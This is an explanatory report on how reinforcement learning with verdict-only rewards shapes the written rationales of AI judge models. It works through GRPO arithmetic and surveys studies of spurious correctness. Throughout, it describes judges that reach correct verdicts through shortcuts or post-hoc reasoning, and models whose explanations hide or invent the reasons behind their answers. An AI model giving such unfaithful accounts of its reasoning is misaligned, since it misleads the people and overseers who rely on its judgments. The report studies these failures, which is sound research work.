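# Formulaic and Verdict-First Rationales in Reinforcement-Trained AI Judges

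## What a reinforcement-trained judge is and how its written reasons can go wrong

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates answers, most often ones written by other language models. Given a question and one or more answers, it produces a verdict, which is its final choice or score, and a rationale, which is the text giving its reasons for that verdict. Since 2025, many developers have trained judges by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward usually depends on the verdict and not on the rationale, so how training affects the rationale is an open question.

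Suppose a user asks whether a dog can have grapes as a treat and wants the reply in one or two sentences. Answer A warns that grapes can cause kidney failure in dogs, even in small amounts, and suggests a slice of apple. Answer B calls grapes a healthy snack, recommends up to ten a day and adds a bulleted list of serving tips. A judge might write:

> Answer B recommends up to ten grapes a day, but grapes can cause kidney failure in dogs. Answer A warns of this and offers a safe substitute. Answer B also adds a list of tips, although the user asked for one or two sentences. Verdict: A.

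Some judges name a winner, as here. Others give each answer a score, and the higher score wins.

Developers use judges for grading because human grading is slow, costly and often inconsistent. A judge can score a model on a benchmark or pick the best of several candidate answers. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge that compares candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament. Judges also supply rewards for training other models, and researchers call judges in this role generative reward models. Mistakes do more damage in training than in benchmarking. If Answer A is better but the judge prefers it only because it is short, the benchmark score is still correct, but a model trained on that judgment learns to write short answers.

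Rationales are supposed to help people catch problems like this. Older reward models return only a number, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, call opaque because no intermediate steps justify it. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) lists explanations among a judge's standard outputs and says they let users follow how it reached its decision. *Reward Reasoning Model* goes further and refers to "interpretable and faithful feedback" from generative reward models. The feedback is interpretable in the sense that anyone can read it, but researchers have to test whether it is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict.

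### How reinforcement learning trains a judge

Training starts from preference pairs, each made up of a question, two answers and a label that marks the better answer. Human annotators can supply the label, or developers can build the pair so that they know in advance which answer is better. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 pairs with known better answers to train the judge J1. For 17,000 chat prompts, they had a model distort the user's request and answer the distorted version, which gave a poor answer to the original. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the poor answer was one that reached the wrong result.

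The judge then reads a pair and writes several outputs, each with a rationale and a verdict. A program extracts the verdicts, compares them with the label and assigns rewards. A training method such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) then reinforces the outputs whose rewards were above the group's average. Nobody has to write example rationales at this stage.

A verdict-only reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. Whitehouse and colleagues give 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, while RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model use +1 and −1. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses +1 and −1 for DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that scores answers. When DeepSeek-GRM compares several answers, it receives +1 if it gives the best one the highest score. In the grape example, a verdict of A receives the full reward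 whether the text before it discusses kidneys or bullet points. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that this kind of reward ignores the quality of the judgment.

Developers sometimes add other terms to the reward, such as a format reward for putting the output in a required structure, typically with the reasoning between one pair of tags and the verdict between another. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) awards 1.0 when all tags are correct and in order, and deducts 0.5 for scores off the ten-point scale or 1.0 for severe formatting errors. The ranking of the two answers adds 2.0 if correct and subtracts 1.5 if wrong. The format check covers only the tags and the scale, so a sentence of filler between the tags passes as easily as a careful comparison. J1's main recipe has no format reward, and DeepSeek-GRM instead uses a stronger penalty for drifting from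 the starting model.

A length penalty is a reward term that lowers the reward for longer output. A token cap is a hard limit on output length, counted in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Text beyond the cap is cut off or receives no reward. JudgeLRM capped each response at 2,048 tokens during training. One variant also used a length term that added 0.2 to the reward when the reasoning exceeded 120 tokens and subtracted 1.0 when the output hit the cap. When the verdict comes last, hitting the cap may cut off the verdict as well as the end of the reasoning.

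### Three ways a rationale can change

A formulaic rationale consists of stock phrases that would fit many different answer pairs:

> Answer A is more accurate and helpful. It addresses the user's request clearly, while Answer B is less relevant and lacks precision. Verdict: A.

The rationale no longer mentions dogs or grapes. Its two sentences aren't exactly false, but they contain no claim a reader could look up, and they could appear above thousands of other verdicts.

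A rationale can also shrink:

> B unsafe. A.

The decisive reason survives here, although the evidence for it (ten grapes a day, kidney failure) does not. Brevity is therefore a different fault from vagueness, and sometimes no fault at all. A token cap does something cruder:

> Answer B recommends up to ten grapes a day, but grapes can cause

This fragment is more specific than the stock phrases above, yet it never reaches a verdict.

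A verdict-first rationale states or presupposes the verdict before giving the evidence for it:

> Answer A is clearly better. It warns that grapes can cause kidney failure in dogs, and apple is a safe substitute. Answer B recommends ten grapes a day. Verdict: A.

The verdict-first example gives the same main facts as the original rationale in a different order. The order matters to people who suspect post-hoc rationalization, which means giving reasons that did not produce the verdict. A rationale can also become both formulaic and verdict-first, as in the formulaic example above, which names the winner in its first sentence.

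### What "verdict first" can mean

The phrase covers three different things, and evidence about one of them is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

"Verdict-first" can refer to the order that the output format requires. *JudgeLM* (2023) describes an early fine-tuned judge that writes its scores first and detailed reasons last, "if needed". *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) mentions a system for grading image captions that scores the caption before being asked "Why?". Language models generate each token from the ones before it, so text that comes after a verdict cannot have influenced it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about models that choose an action and then explain it. The considerations named in such an explanation may still have driven the choice.

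The order in which a judge must give its reasons and verdict affects the verdict. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), one version of GPT-4 gave a set of flawed dialogues an average score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first, though the reasons were similar in both cases. Some researchers prefer the score first. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that this order improved agreement with human annotators and reduced each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10. Most of the reinforcement-trained judges described above give their reasoning first and their verdict last.

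"Verdict first" can also describe reasoning that opens by revealing the preference. A judge can follow a reasons-first format and still begin its reasoning with "Answer A is clearly the better answer", so that the official verdict only repeats it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found a verdict already settled in the reasoning when studying judges that check claims against evidence. To see how close one judge had come to choosing a different label, Xu measured the probability it gave to the verdict word it wrote. The lowest value across 279 responses was 0.99998. The required format put a reasoning field before the verdict field, and the reasoning had already settled the label before the judge reached the verdict.

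Finally, the phrase can refer to the moment at which the model has in effect decided, which need not show on the page at all. Researchers look for it with probes, small classifiers that try to predict a model's eventual answer from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. The results so far depend on the task:

- Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could read the final answer of two large reasoning models long before the text revealed it, mostly on questions that call for recall. On harder questions the gap was much smaller.
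- Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could in some cases predict whether a model would call a software tool before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations so as to flip the decision, the reasoning often justified the new choice.
- *Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a model that decides whether to intervene. The decision stayed hard to predict through most of the reasoning and became readable only near the end. When the same model answered without reasoning, its decision was readable from the start.

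None of these models was judging answer pairs. A probe may also detect information that the model doesn't use. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) covers 64 judges and finds that their activations can contain information about human preferences that their verdicts miss, but it leaves open whether a judge uses it. An answer that a probe can read early may be only a leaning rather than a final decision.

A rationale can therefore be post-hoc even when it comes before the verdict, as in the examples used to train some RM-R1 models. Before reinforcement learning, the developers taught these models to reason by having them imitate rationales written by stronger models. They told the stronger models which answer had won, instructed them to justify that choice, and then attached the verdict at the end. Liu and colleagues tried something similar when they collected starting examples for DeepSeek-GRM, and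 noticed that a model that had seen the right answer sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

Reasons written before the verdict can also fail to constrain it. In one of Xu's experiments, the judge had to list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 27 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. On 18 of them, it had listed evidence for the other side.

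The inference fails in the other direction too. A judge may weigh both answers properly in a private draft and then open its public explanation with the conclusion, as many human reviewers do. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other, and takes them as a sign that the judge often picks the winner first. That may well be right, but one-sided praise could also be a habit of style, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

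### Four properties that are easily confused

A verdict is correct if it matches the label, which is little evidence that the judge's reasons are good. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer consoles the user and gives advice in a bulleted list, while the other lectures about the amygdala. The judge rightly prefers the consoling answer, but the reason it gives is that bullet points are easy to scan. The reference judgment prefers the same answer for its empathy. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the reference reasons.

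A judge can choose the right answer for reasons that humans would not accept, so researchers have to check the reasons separately. For *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), annotators reviewed 49 machine-written critiques and marked each correct only if it accurately identified issues in the response. Wang and colleagues measure what they call rationale consistency by breaking human experts' comments into single points and counting how many the judge also makes. In one of their cases, a user wants short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that the experts preferred. o3 made three of the experts' four points, including that the losing answer broke the limit and never named the product. o3-mini made none of the four points and instead praised the winner's emoji and its heading, which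 promised ads under 100 characters, without checking the length.

That heading shows why being specific to the pair of answers is a separate property. o3-mini's remark refers to something that is in one answer and not in the other, so it is not a stock phrase, but it still misses what mattered to the experts. A specific reason can even be false, as it would be if the judge of the grape answers wrote that Answer B recommends fifty a day. Specificity lets a reader check the reason against the answers.

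A rationale is faithful if its stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, contrast this with a rationalized explanation, which persuades human readers but cites features that did not cause the decision. The model rationale about the grapes could be a rationalized explanation. It is correct, acceptable and specific, but a judge might have written it after choosing A simply because A came first. When Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers on one benchmark, the smaller version of J1 changed its verdict on 36.8% of the pairs. A rationale that discusses only the content of the answers omits the influence of their order. Conversely, a judge that wrote "I chose A because it was listed first" might be faithful, but no human would accept the reason. Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to establish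 because it depends on what happened inside the model, while the other three can be checked against a label, an expert or the answers themselves.

Studies also differ in which text they examine. Many recent models write a private reasoning trace before the reply that the user sees, so a judge may have both a trace and a displayed explanation. JudgeLRM gives its reasons only in the trace, since its visible answer consists of two scores. Boppana and colleagues study private traces. Tapwal and colleagues study the displayed explanation and check whether it changes when they attach a misleading label to an unchanged text. Wang and colleagues score a list of reasons that the judge writes before its verdict. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) compares trace and explanation directly. The researchers plant a hint in a model's private trace, ask the model afterwards why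 it left something out of its answer, and sort the replies by whether they disclose the hint, invent another reason or evade the question. A displayed explanation can fail to disclose the hint even when the private trace did shape the answer.

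## What the reward pays for and what it ignores

A verdict-only reward ignores the rationale. Whether a judge trained with it ends up writing careful rationales or generic ones also depends on how the training method turns rewards into changes in the model and how often each kind of rationale leads to the right verdict.

### One advantage for the whole output

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the work that introduced GRPO, had a model write 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. Each solution received a reward, and the method converted the rewards into advantages:

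> advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of every token in an output with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an output with a negative advantage. A larger advantage changes the probabilities more, up to a limit per update.

Every token in an output gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the sentence about kidney failure, a sentence of filler, or the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* and Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, both state this explicitly when they describe GRPO for judges.

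Suppose a judge writes eight outputs about the grape answers, and A is the correct choice. Three outputs compare the answers carefully in 600 tokens each and choose A. Three use stock phrases, in 100 tokens each, and also choose A. The last two choose B. With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the group mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The careful and generic outputs that choose A all get the same advantage of 0.25 ÷ 0.43, or +0.58, and the two that choose B each get −1.73.

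RM-R1 uses +1 and −1 as the rewards, which gives the same advantages because the mean and standard deviation change with the rewards. If all eight verdicts are correct, the standard deviation is zero. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that implementations then skip the group or add a small constant to the denominator, and either way the advantages are zero. A judge that always gets a pair right therefore learns nothing more from it, however poor its rationales are.

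One part of the GRPO objective, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, acts directly on the wording. It favors text that the starting model was already likely to produce, whether that text is good or bad. Its strength varies a lot. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, while Xu and colleagues trained their judge with 0.0001.

### What a length penalty changes

If a correct output instead earns 1 minus 0.0005 per token, and a wrong output still earns 0, then a careful correct output earns 0.70 and a generic correct one earns 0.95.

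| Outputs | Tokens each | Advantage, verdict-only reward | Advantage with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 careful, correct | 600 | +0.58 | +0.22 |
| 3 generic, correct | 100 | +0.58 | +0.89 |
| 2 wrong | any | −1.73 | −1.66 |

Training still reinforces the careful outputs, but it reinforces the generic ones four times as strongly.

In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) analyse this form of reward for mathematics and find that wrong outputs make the length penalty harsher. The correct outputs in the example average 350 tokens, and a fair comparison would penalise the careful output only for the 250 tokens it uses beyond that. But GRPO compares it with the mean of the whole group, including the two wrong outputs, which receive no length penalty. This lowers the length standard to three quarters of 350, about 263 tokens, so GRPO penalises the careful output for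 an excess of 337. The more often a judge is wrong about a pair, the lower this standard falls. Peng and colleagues point out that this most affects hard problems, where long reasoning is most likely to be necessary.

On easy pairs, which the judge already gets right, even a tiny length penalty can strongly discourage careful, correct rationales. Suppose all eight outputs are correct, four careful and four generic. A verdict-only reward produces no update. With the penalty, the careful outputs receive 0.70 and the generic ones 0.95, solely because of length, so their advantages are −1 and +1. Making the penalty ten times smaller leaves these advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor.

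Accuracy can make up for length, and the break-even point is easy to work out. If careful outputs are right with probability p, they earn 0.70 × p on average. If generic outputs are right with probability q, they earn 0.95 × q. Careful outputs earn more only when

> p > (0.95 ÷ 0.70) × q, or about 1.36 × q.

If generic outputs are right 65% of the time, careful ones have to be right more than 88% of the time to earn more reward. Once generic outputs are right more than 74% of the time, even a careful judge that never errs earns less. Halving the penalty lowers the 88% threshold to about 75%. With no penalty, careful outputs earn more whenever they are right more often than generic ones.

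A lead of 23 percentage points is a large gain to expect from careful reasoning. For comparison, reinforcement learning raised the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of J1 from 54.7% to 59.2% on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of paired right and wrong answers to questions with checkable solutions. However, the 65% is invented, and a real penalty might be much weaker or apply only beyond some length.

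### Guessing between two answers

Even without a length penalty, a judge can be right for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* attributes this to the small number of possible verdicts. A mathematics problem may have thousands of possible answers, so a solution that reaches the right one probably rests on correct reasoning. A judge comparing two answers has only two possible verdicts, so guessing would be right half the time. Developers who train models on mathematics often remove true/false and multiple-choice questions for this reason, or make them open-ended, but they can't do that with a comparison of two answers.

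In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what caused the French Revolution. Answer B attributes it mainly to Louis XVI's weakness, which the human reviewer marks as a historical inaccuracy. The judge calls both answers factually correct and prefers A for its structure. Because the verdict is right, a reward based only on the verdict gives the judge full credit, even though it missed the error.

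To measure how often this happens, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether each judge's critique matched human critiques of the same answer pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset. One version of RM-R1, trained on verdicts with reinforcement learning, gave flawed critiques with 44% of its correct verdicts. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. A gap this large fits the argument, although the comparison is a little unfair to judges, since two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons, while a proof is either valid or invalid.

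A hypothetical example shows how the number of possible verdicts produces such a gap. Suppose 60% of a judge's rationales are sound and lead to the right verdict 95% of the time, while the rest are unsound but still lead to the right verdict 60% of the time. Then 30% of the correct verdicts come with unsound rationales. In mathematics, unsound reasoning might reach the right answer only 5% of the time, which would lower that share to 3%.

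The same paper found that critiques attached to wrong verdicts were almost always flawed. A wrong verdict is therefore fairly reliable evidence about a judge's reasoning, unlike a correct one.

### When better reasoning pays

The argument so far leaves out that unsound rationales, though rewarded when they happen to be right, are also punished when they are wrong, and they are wrong more often than sound ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, then under GRPO with large groups, correct reasoning has a positive average advantage and incorrect reasoning has a negative one, even if nobody grades the reasoning itself.

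In the invented example, sound rationales average +0.36 and unsound ones −0.54. With the mathematics figures, they average +0.73 and −1.10. The two-way choice roughly halves the gap between them, but training still favours sound reasoning.

Training can reinforce useful reasoning even when every token in an output gets the same advantage, as in GRPO. A single output doesn't reveal which sentences helped, but over thousands of outputs, a sentence that makes the right verdict more likely will appear more often in rewarded outputs than in punished ones, whereas filler will appear about equally in both. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows mathematically that GRPO's average update points towards a higher success rate. So a judge that checks whether grapes are toxic to dogs will be reinforced for checking if checking makes its verdicts more accurate.

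In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model misjudged other models' answers to questions it could solve itself. Before training, it did so on 37.3% of these questions. Training with a verdict-only reward reduced this to 30.4%, so the judge had apparently learned to make better use of what it knew. When they added a reward for solving the question correctly before judging, the share fell to 21.1%, so the verdict-only reward had left considerable room for improvement.

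The theorem's proof uses only the fact that correct reasoning raises accuracy, so the theorem applies equally to anything else that does. If the better answer in the training data is usually the longer one, "prefer the longer answer" also has a positive average advantage, at least until the judge finds something more accurate. A coin toss is right only half the time, so it loses out to any more accurate method. A shortcut that is right 65% or 80% of the time is harder to beat, and the judge can write any rationale to go with it.

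A model may also improve without relying on its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 puzzle-like tasks, rewarding it only for correct answers. They cut its reasoning short at successive points and checked how much its answer depended on the missing part. On 19 of the tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training. Dependence rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where the reasoning mattered least, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason first.

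None of those tasks was judging, so the 50-point threshold may not carry over. If it does, that is bad news, because a judge that starts at chance in a two-way choice can gain at most 50 points. The 8-billion-parameter J1 improved by less than 20 points on every reported benchmark.

### Text after the verdict

If a judge states its verdict before explaining it, the explanation cannot affect the verdict. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) prove that, in their simplified model of reasoning, the average training update favours a step only if taking it raises the chance of success. Since the verdict already determines success, no wording of the explanation can change that chance, so the average update would not favour one wording over another.

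The explanation still receives an advantage, because GRPO gives one to every token. In the group of eight, an explanation that follows a correct verdict gets +0.58, whether it is an accurate account of grape toxicity or a false claim about apples. But raising the probability of one explanation lowers the probability of the others, and since they would all have received the same advantage, these effects cancel on average. In any single update, the wording that the judge happens to sample still becomes slightly more likely after a correct verdict and slightly less likely after a wrong one. Over a long run these chance effects may cause the explanations to drift, and only the penalty for diverging from the starting model limits this.

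Once a length penalty is added, every token after the verdict lowers the reward and cannot raise it, so the judge gets the most reward by giving no explanation after the verdict.

Verdict-first rationales are a milder case when the format puts reasons before the official verdict. A judge that opens with "Answer A is clearly better" can still notice a mistake and switch to B before giving its official verdict. If it sometimes does so, the text in between can raise the reward. If it never switches, that text has no more effect on the reward than an explanation written afterwards. A verdict-only reward favours formulaic or verdict-first rationales only to the extent that they make verdicts more accurate.

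### Paying only for verdicts that survive a swap

One way to reduce the reward for guessing is to have the judge compare each pair of answers twice, once in each order. Whitehouse and colleagues tested this for J1 with a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge picks the better answer both times. A judge that guesses at random is right half the time on one order but only a quarter of the time on both. A judge that always picks the first answer falls from 50% to zero.

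The researchers compared this reward with an ordinary verdict reward, training on both orders with each. They measured consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. For the 8-billion-parameter model, consistent accuracy rose from 39.1% to 43.9% on PPE Correctness and from 42.0% to 45.4% on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs.

The JudgeBench gain is 12 pairs and may be noise. In another run, the researchers added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, which should make no difference under GRPO's arithmetic, yet consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 42.0% to 44.9%. The PPE Correctness result is more reliable because it is based on about 12,700 pairs.

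The judge's improvement on PPE Correctness was mostly in consistency. The share of pairs on which its verdict changed with the order of the responses fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. Accuracy fell slightly in each order, from 59.2% to 58.4% in one and from 58.4% to 58.2% in the other. The judge was right in both orders more often, but it was also wrong in both orders more often, by at least three percentage points. The reward seems to have made the judge more consistent without making it better at telling which answer was right.

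Xu and colleagues also treat verdicts that change with the order of the answers as a sign of guessing, and they compare outputs across both orders within GRPO. Their judge writes 16 outputs for each order of a pair, and each output gets the sum of two advantages, one relative to the outputs for its own order and one relative to all 32. If the judge always picks the first answer, all its outputs within an order earn the same reward, so their advantages under ordinary GRPO are zero. Pooling the orders exposes the bias because the rewards differ between them. On JudgeBench, consistent accuracy reached 56.9%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary GRPO on a balanced dataset.

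Neither method prevents a shortcut that depends on the answers themselves, such as preferring the longer one, because swapping the order doesn't change which answer is longer. If that preference is right 65% of the time in one order, it is right in both orders 65% of the time. A consistency reward can even favour such a shortcut over genuine but inconsistent reasoning. A careful judge that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors in the two orders, gets both right only 64% of the time, so it receives slightly less reward than a judge that always picks the longer answer. Careful judges probably make many of the same mistakes in both orders, which would reduce the effect.

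J1's training pairs may allow another shortcut of this kind. For the chat prompts, the worse answer responds to a distorted version of the request. A judge could do well by checking only which answer fits the request, and swapping the order of the answers would not reveal this.

### Does GRPO have a length bias of its own?

The original GRPO formula divides each output's contribution by its length. In the worked example, the three generic outputs have the same advantage as the careful ones, +0.58, but they are 100 tokens long instead of 600, so the formula reinforces each of their tokens six times as strongly.

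*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that dividing by output length biases training towards short correct outputs and long wrong ones, because a longer wrong output spreads the penalty over more tokens. The researchers removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and trained a model on mathematics problems. Its wrong answers became much shorter than under standard GRPO. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that dividing by each output's length left one small model with longer wrong outputs than right ones. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), training with a simpler method that has the same bias led to longer outputs when it used wrong answers as well as right ones.

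This bias doesn't automatically favour a judge's generic rationales, because short outputs gain more when they are right but also lose more when they are wrong. If generic and careful rationales are equally accurate on a pair, the gains and losses of each cancel on average, whatever their length. If the careful ones are more accurate, they still become more likely, but more slowly than if they were short. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also concludes that the effect is minor in GRPO because right and wrong outputs roughly balance. It predicts some shift towards shorter outputs when accuracy is high and towards longer ones when accuracy is low, and finds the bias much stronger in GSPO, a related method.

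Dividing by length affects explanations more when they come after the verdict. The verdict has already fixed the sign of the advantage, so the division favours short explanations after right verdicts and long ones after wrong verdicts. The judge isn't told whether its verdict is right, but its confidence may predict this, so it could learn to write shorter explanations when it is confident.

Many current training programs avoid the problem by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight for the same advantage. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning libraries now do this, including verl, the library behind J1. In 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found division by output length in verl's code for PPO, the method from which GRPO derives. Two judges whose developers both report using GRPO may therefore differ in whether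 they have this bias.

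## Rationales before and after training on verdicts alone

A judge rewarded only for its verdicts can write either careful or empty rationales, so researchers have to measure which kind it ends up writing. They have surveyed the rationales of many trained judges, and two teams have also scored the same models before and after training. Only these before-and-after comparisons can show what training changed, though they cover far fewer models than the surveys.

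### Scoring a rationale against human reasons

To measure rationale consistency, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 answer pairs from HelpSteer3, divided equally among coding, science, general conversation and multilingual tasks. They had GPT-5 split the human experts' comments into separate points, keeping only specific points about faults and dropping general remarks and most praise. Each pair has three to seven points, 4.4 on average.

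The judge lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. A second language model matches the two lists and gives each human point a score from 0 to 1. A point scores 0 if the judge missed it or touched on it only in general terms. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad reason can't collect credit several times over. The result for one pair is

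> rationale consistency = total score ÷ number of human points,

and the figure for a judge is the average over all pairs.

In one example, a user asked for a story that takes characters from the manga *Naruto* to another planet. The experts preferred Answer B and made three points against Answer A: it has two characters called Hinata, it strays from the request, and it barely develops the setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash also chose B. Its reasons included B's better plot and greater descriptiveness, which matched none of the experts' points. It also mentioned that A has "a Hinata dragon" but didn't explain why that was a problem, so it earned only 0.25 for the first point. Its consistency score was 0.25 ÷ 3, or 8.3%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same verdict, made all three points and scored 100%.

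Lai and colleagues measure spurious correctness with a yes-or-no test of each correct verdict. Gemini 3 Pro identifies the factors that decided the comparison in a reference rationale and checks whether the judge's rationale names them. The rationale "A is more detailed than B" fails if the deciding factor in the reference is a particular error. A judge can miss several minor points and still pass, but each missed point lowers its rationale consistency.

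### What surveys of finished judges found

Wang and colleagues scored 19 recent models on accuracy and rationale consistency. More accurate models generally had higher rationale consistency, but even the best reached only about 40%. Some models with similar accuracy differed widely in rationale consistency. o3-mini chose the experts' preferred answer about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but had much lower rationale consistency.

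Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its real aims. Their measurements show only that a judge can reach the right verdict without giving the experts' reasons, not that it is hiding anything.

Lai and colleagues found similar gaps on HelpSteer3. RRM-32B, a 32-billion-parameter version of the Reward Reasoning Model, chose the better answer 74.7% of the time, compared with 74.1% for Qwen3-14B, a smaller general-purpose model. But 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the reference, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's and 11.7% of GPT-5's when it reasoned before answering.

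Lai and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering reduces spurious correctness. It did for GPT-5, whose rate without reasoning was 20.5%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But reasoning increased DeepSeek-V3.2's rate on all three of their benchmarks, including from 24.9% to 29.5% on HelpSteer3.

Rates from different surveys aren't comparable, even when the surveys use the same data. On HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro's spurious correctness at 12.4%, less than half the 26% that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reported for its flawed critiques. The rates differ because the two teams used different graders and different reference reasons.

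None of these surveys can isolate the effect of training on verdicts. RRM-32B was trained on verdicts as a judge and Qwen3-14B was not, but they also differ in size, starting model and training data. RRM-32B's reasons may have been just as poor before its developers trained it to judge. Two RM-R1 judges of the same size show how much differences other than verdict training can matter. The same team developed both using verdict rewards, but the version that started from a DeepSeek model had a spurious correctness of 50.7% on HelpSteer3, while the version that started from a Qwen model had 32.9%.

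### Fewer of the experts' reasons

For a controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues trained judges from two Qwen3 models with GRPO and a verdict-only reward. They compared one of these judges with the model it started from, but did not say which of the two models this was. Rationale consistency fell from 25.1% before training to 21.1% after on the HelpSteer3 pairs, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on 207 creative-writing pairs from a different group of annotators.

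Humans made an average of 4.4 points about each HelpSteer3 pair. The judge made roughly 1.1 of these points before training on verdicts alone and roughly 0.9 after, a modest loss from a low starting level. A shorter list of reasons can't explain the drop, because Wang and colleagues required the same number of reasons from every model during evaluation.

The weaker match with the experts' reasons also did not hold back the judge's accuracy on its training data. Wang and colleagues trained a second judge that had to match the experts' reasons as well as their verdict. The two judges' verdict accuracy rose almost identically during training, even though the verdict-only judge's match with the experts' reasons declined steadily. Matching those reasons was apparently unnecessary for accurate verdicts on the training pairs, so the reward did little to preserve the match.

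### What replaced them

To see what the judge wrote instead, Wang and colleagues sorted its reasons into three classes. In the grape example from the start of this report, they would look like this:

- An evidence-grounded reason points to something in the answers: "B recommends ten grapes a day, which could poison the dog."
- A criterion-grounded reason names a standard but not where the answer fails it: "B contains a safety error."
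- A generic or style reason could apply almost anywhere: "A is more helpful."

Before training, most of the model's reasons were evidence-grounded. Verdict-only training shifted them towards the other two classes. Wang and colleagues argue that this happened because checking evidence takes effort and relying on superficial cues earns nearly the same reward.

They also had DeepSeek-R1 check every reason for seven flaws. The examples below are invented.

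| Flaw | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Style only | Concerns format, length or tone | "A is shorter and easier to read." |
| Generic correctness | Calls an answer more correct without evidence | "A is more accurate." |
| Generic relevance | Calls an answer more relevant without pointing to content | "A is more relevant to the question." |
| One-sided praise | Praises one answer without comparing it with the other | "A warns that grapes can cause kidney failure." |
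| Unfalsifiable | Nothing in the answers could confirm or refute it | "A shows a deeper love of animals." |
| Non sequitur | The conclusion does not follow | "B has a list, so its advice is unsafe." |
| Contradiction | Conflicts with another reason in the same rationale | "A never mentions any danger," after praise for its warning |

One-sided praise rose the most, from 17.8% of reasons before training to 62.0% after. Unfalsifiable reasons and reasons about style alone also became more common.

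Some of these flaws are more serious than others. "A is more accurate" gives a reader almost no information. The example of one-sided praise is true and specific, and anyone can check it against Answer A. It only leaves out that B recommends the grapes. The jump to 62.0% therefore shows that the judge stopped comparing the answers within each reason, but much of the praise may still have been accurate and relevant.

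Wang and colleagues print two cases in full that show how mixed the change was. In one, a user wants a list of moves for a fighter in the world of the video game *Streets of Rage*. The experts faulted Answer B for calling the setting "streets of anger", for inconsistent formatting and for leaving out a section on unique abilities. Before training, the judge matched one of these three points by mentioning that A has such a section. After training, it matched none of them. It praised A for its formatting and spelling and for including all the required sections, and it noted that B misspells the fighter's name, Valencia, as "Valcia".

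The later list has more one-sided praise, but it isn't boilerplate, since the remark about "Valcia" applies only to this pair. The drop from one match to none also depends on a fine distinction, because the grader gave credit for noticing A's section on unique abilities but not for noticing that A has every required section.

The other case concerns futurize, a tool that updates old Python code. A user asks how to stop it from adding certain import lines. The experts say Answer A recommends the wrong option. The judge called that option correct both before and after training, so training did not introduce the mistake. But its other reasons became vaguer. Before training, it wrote that B adds an unnecessary setting. Afterwards, it wrote that A is better organised and better anticipates pitfalls, which could describe almost any pair of answers.

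### A mixed result from two other judges

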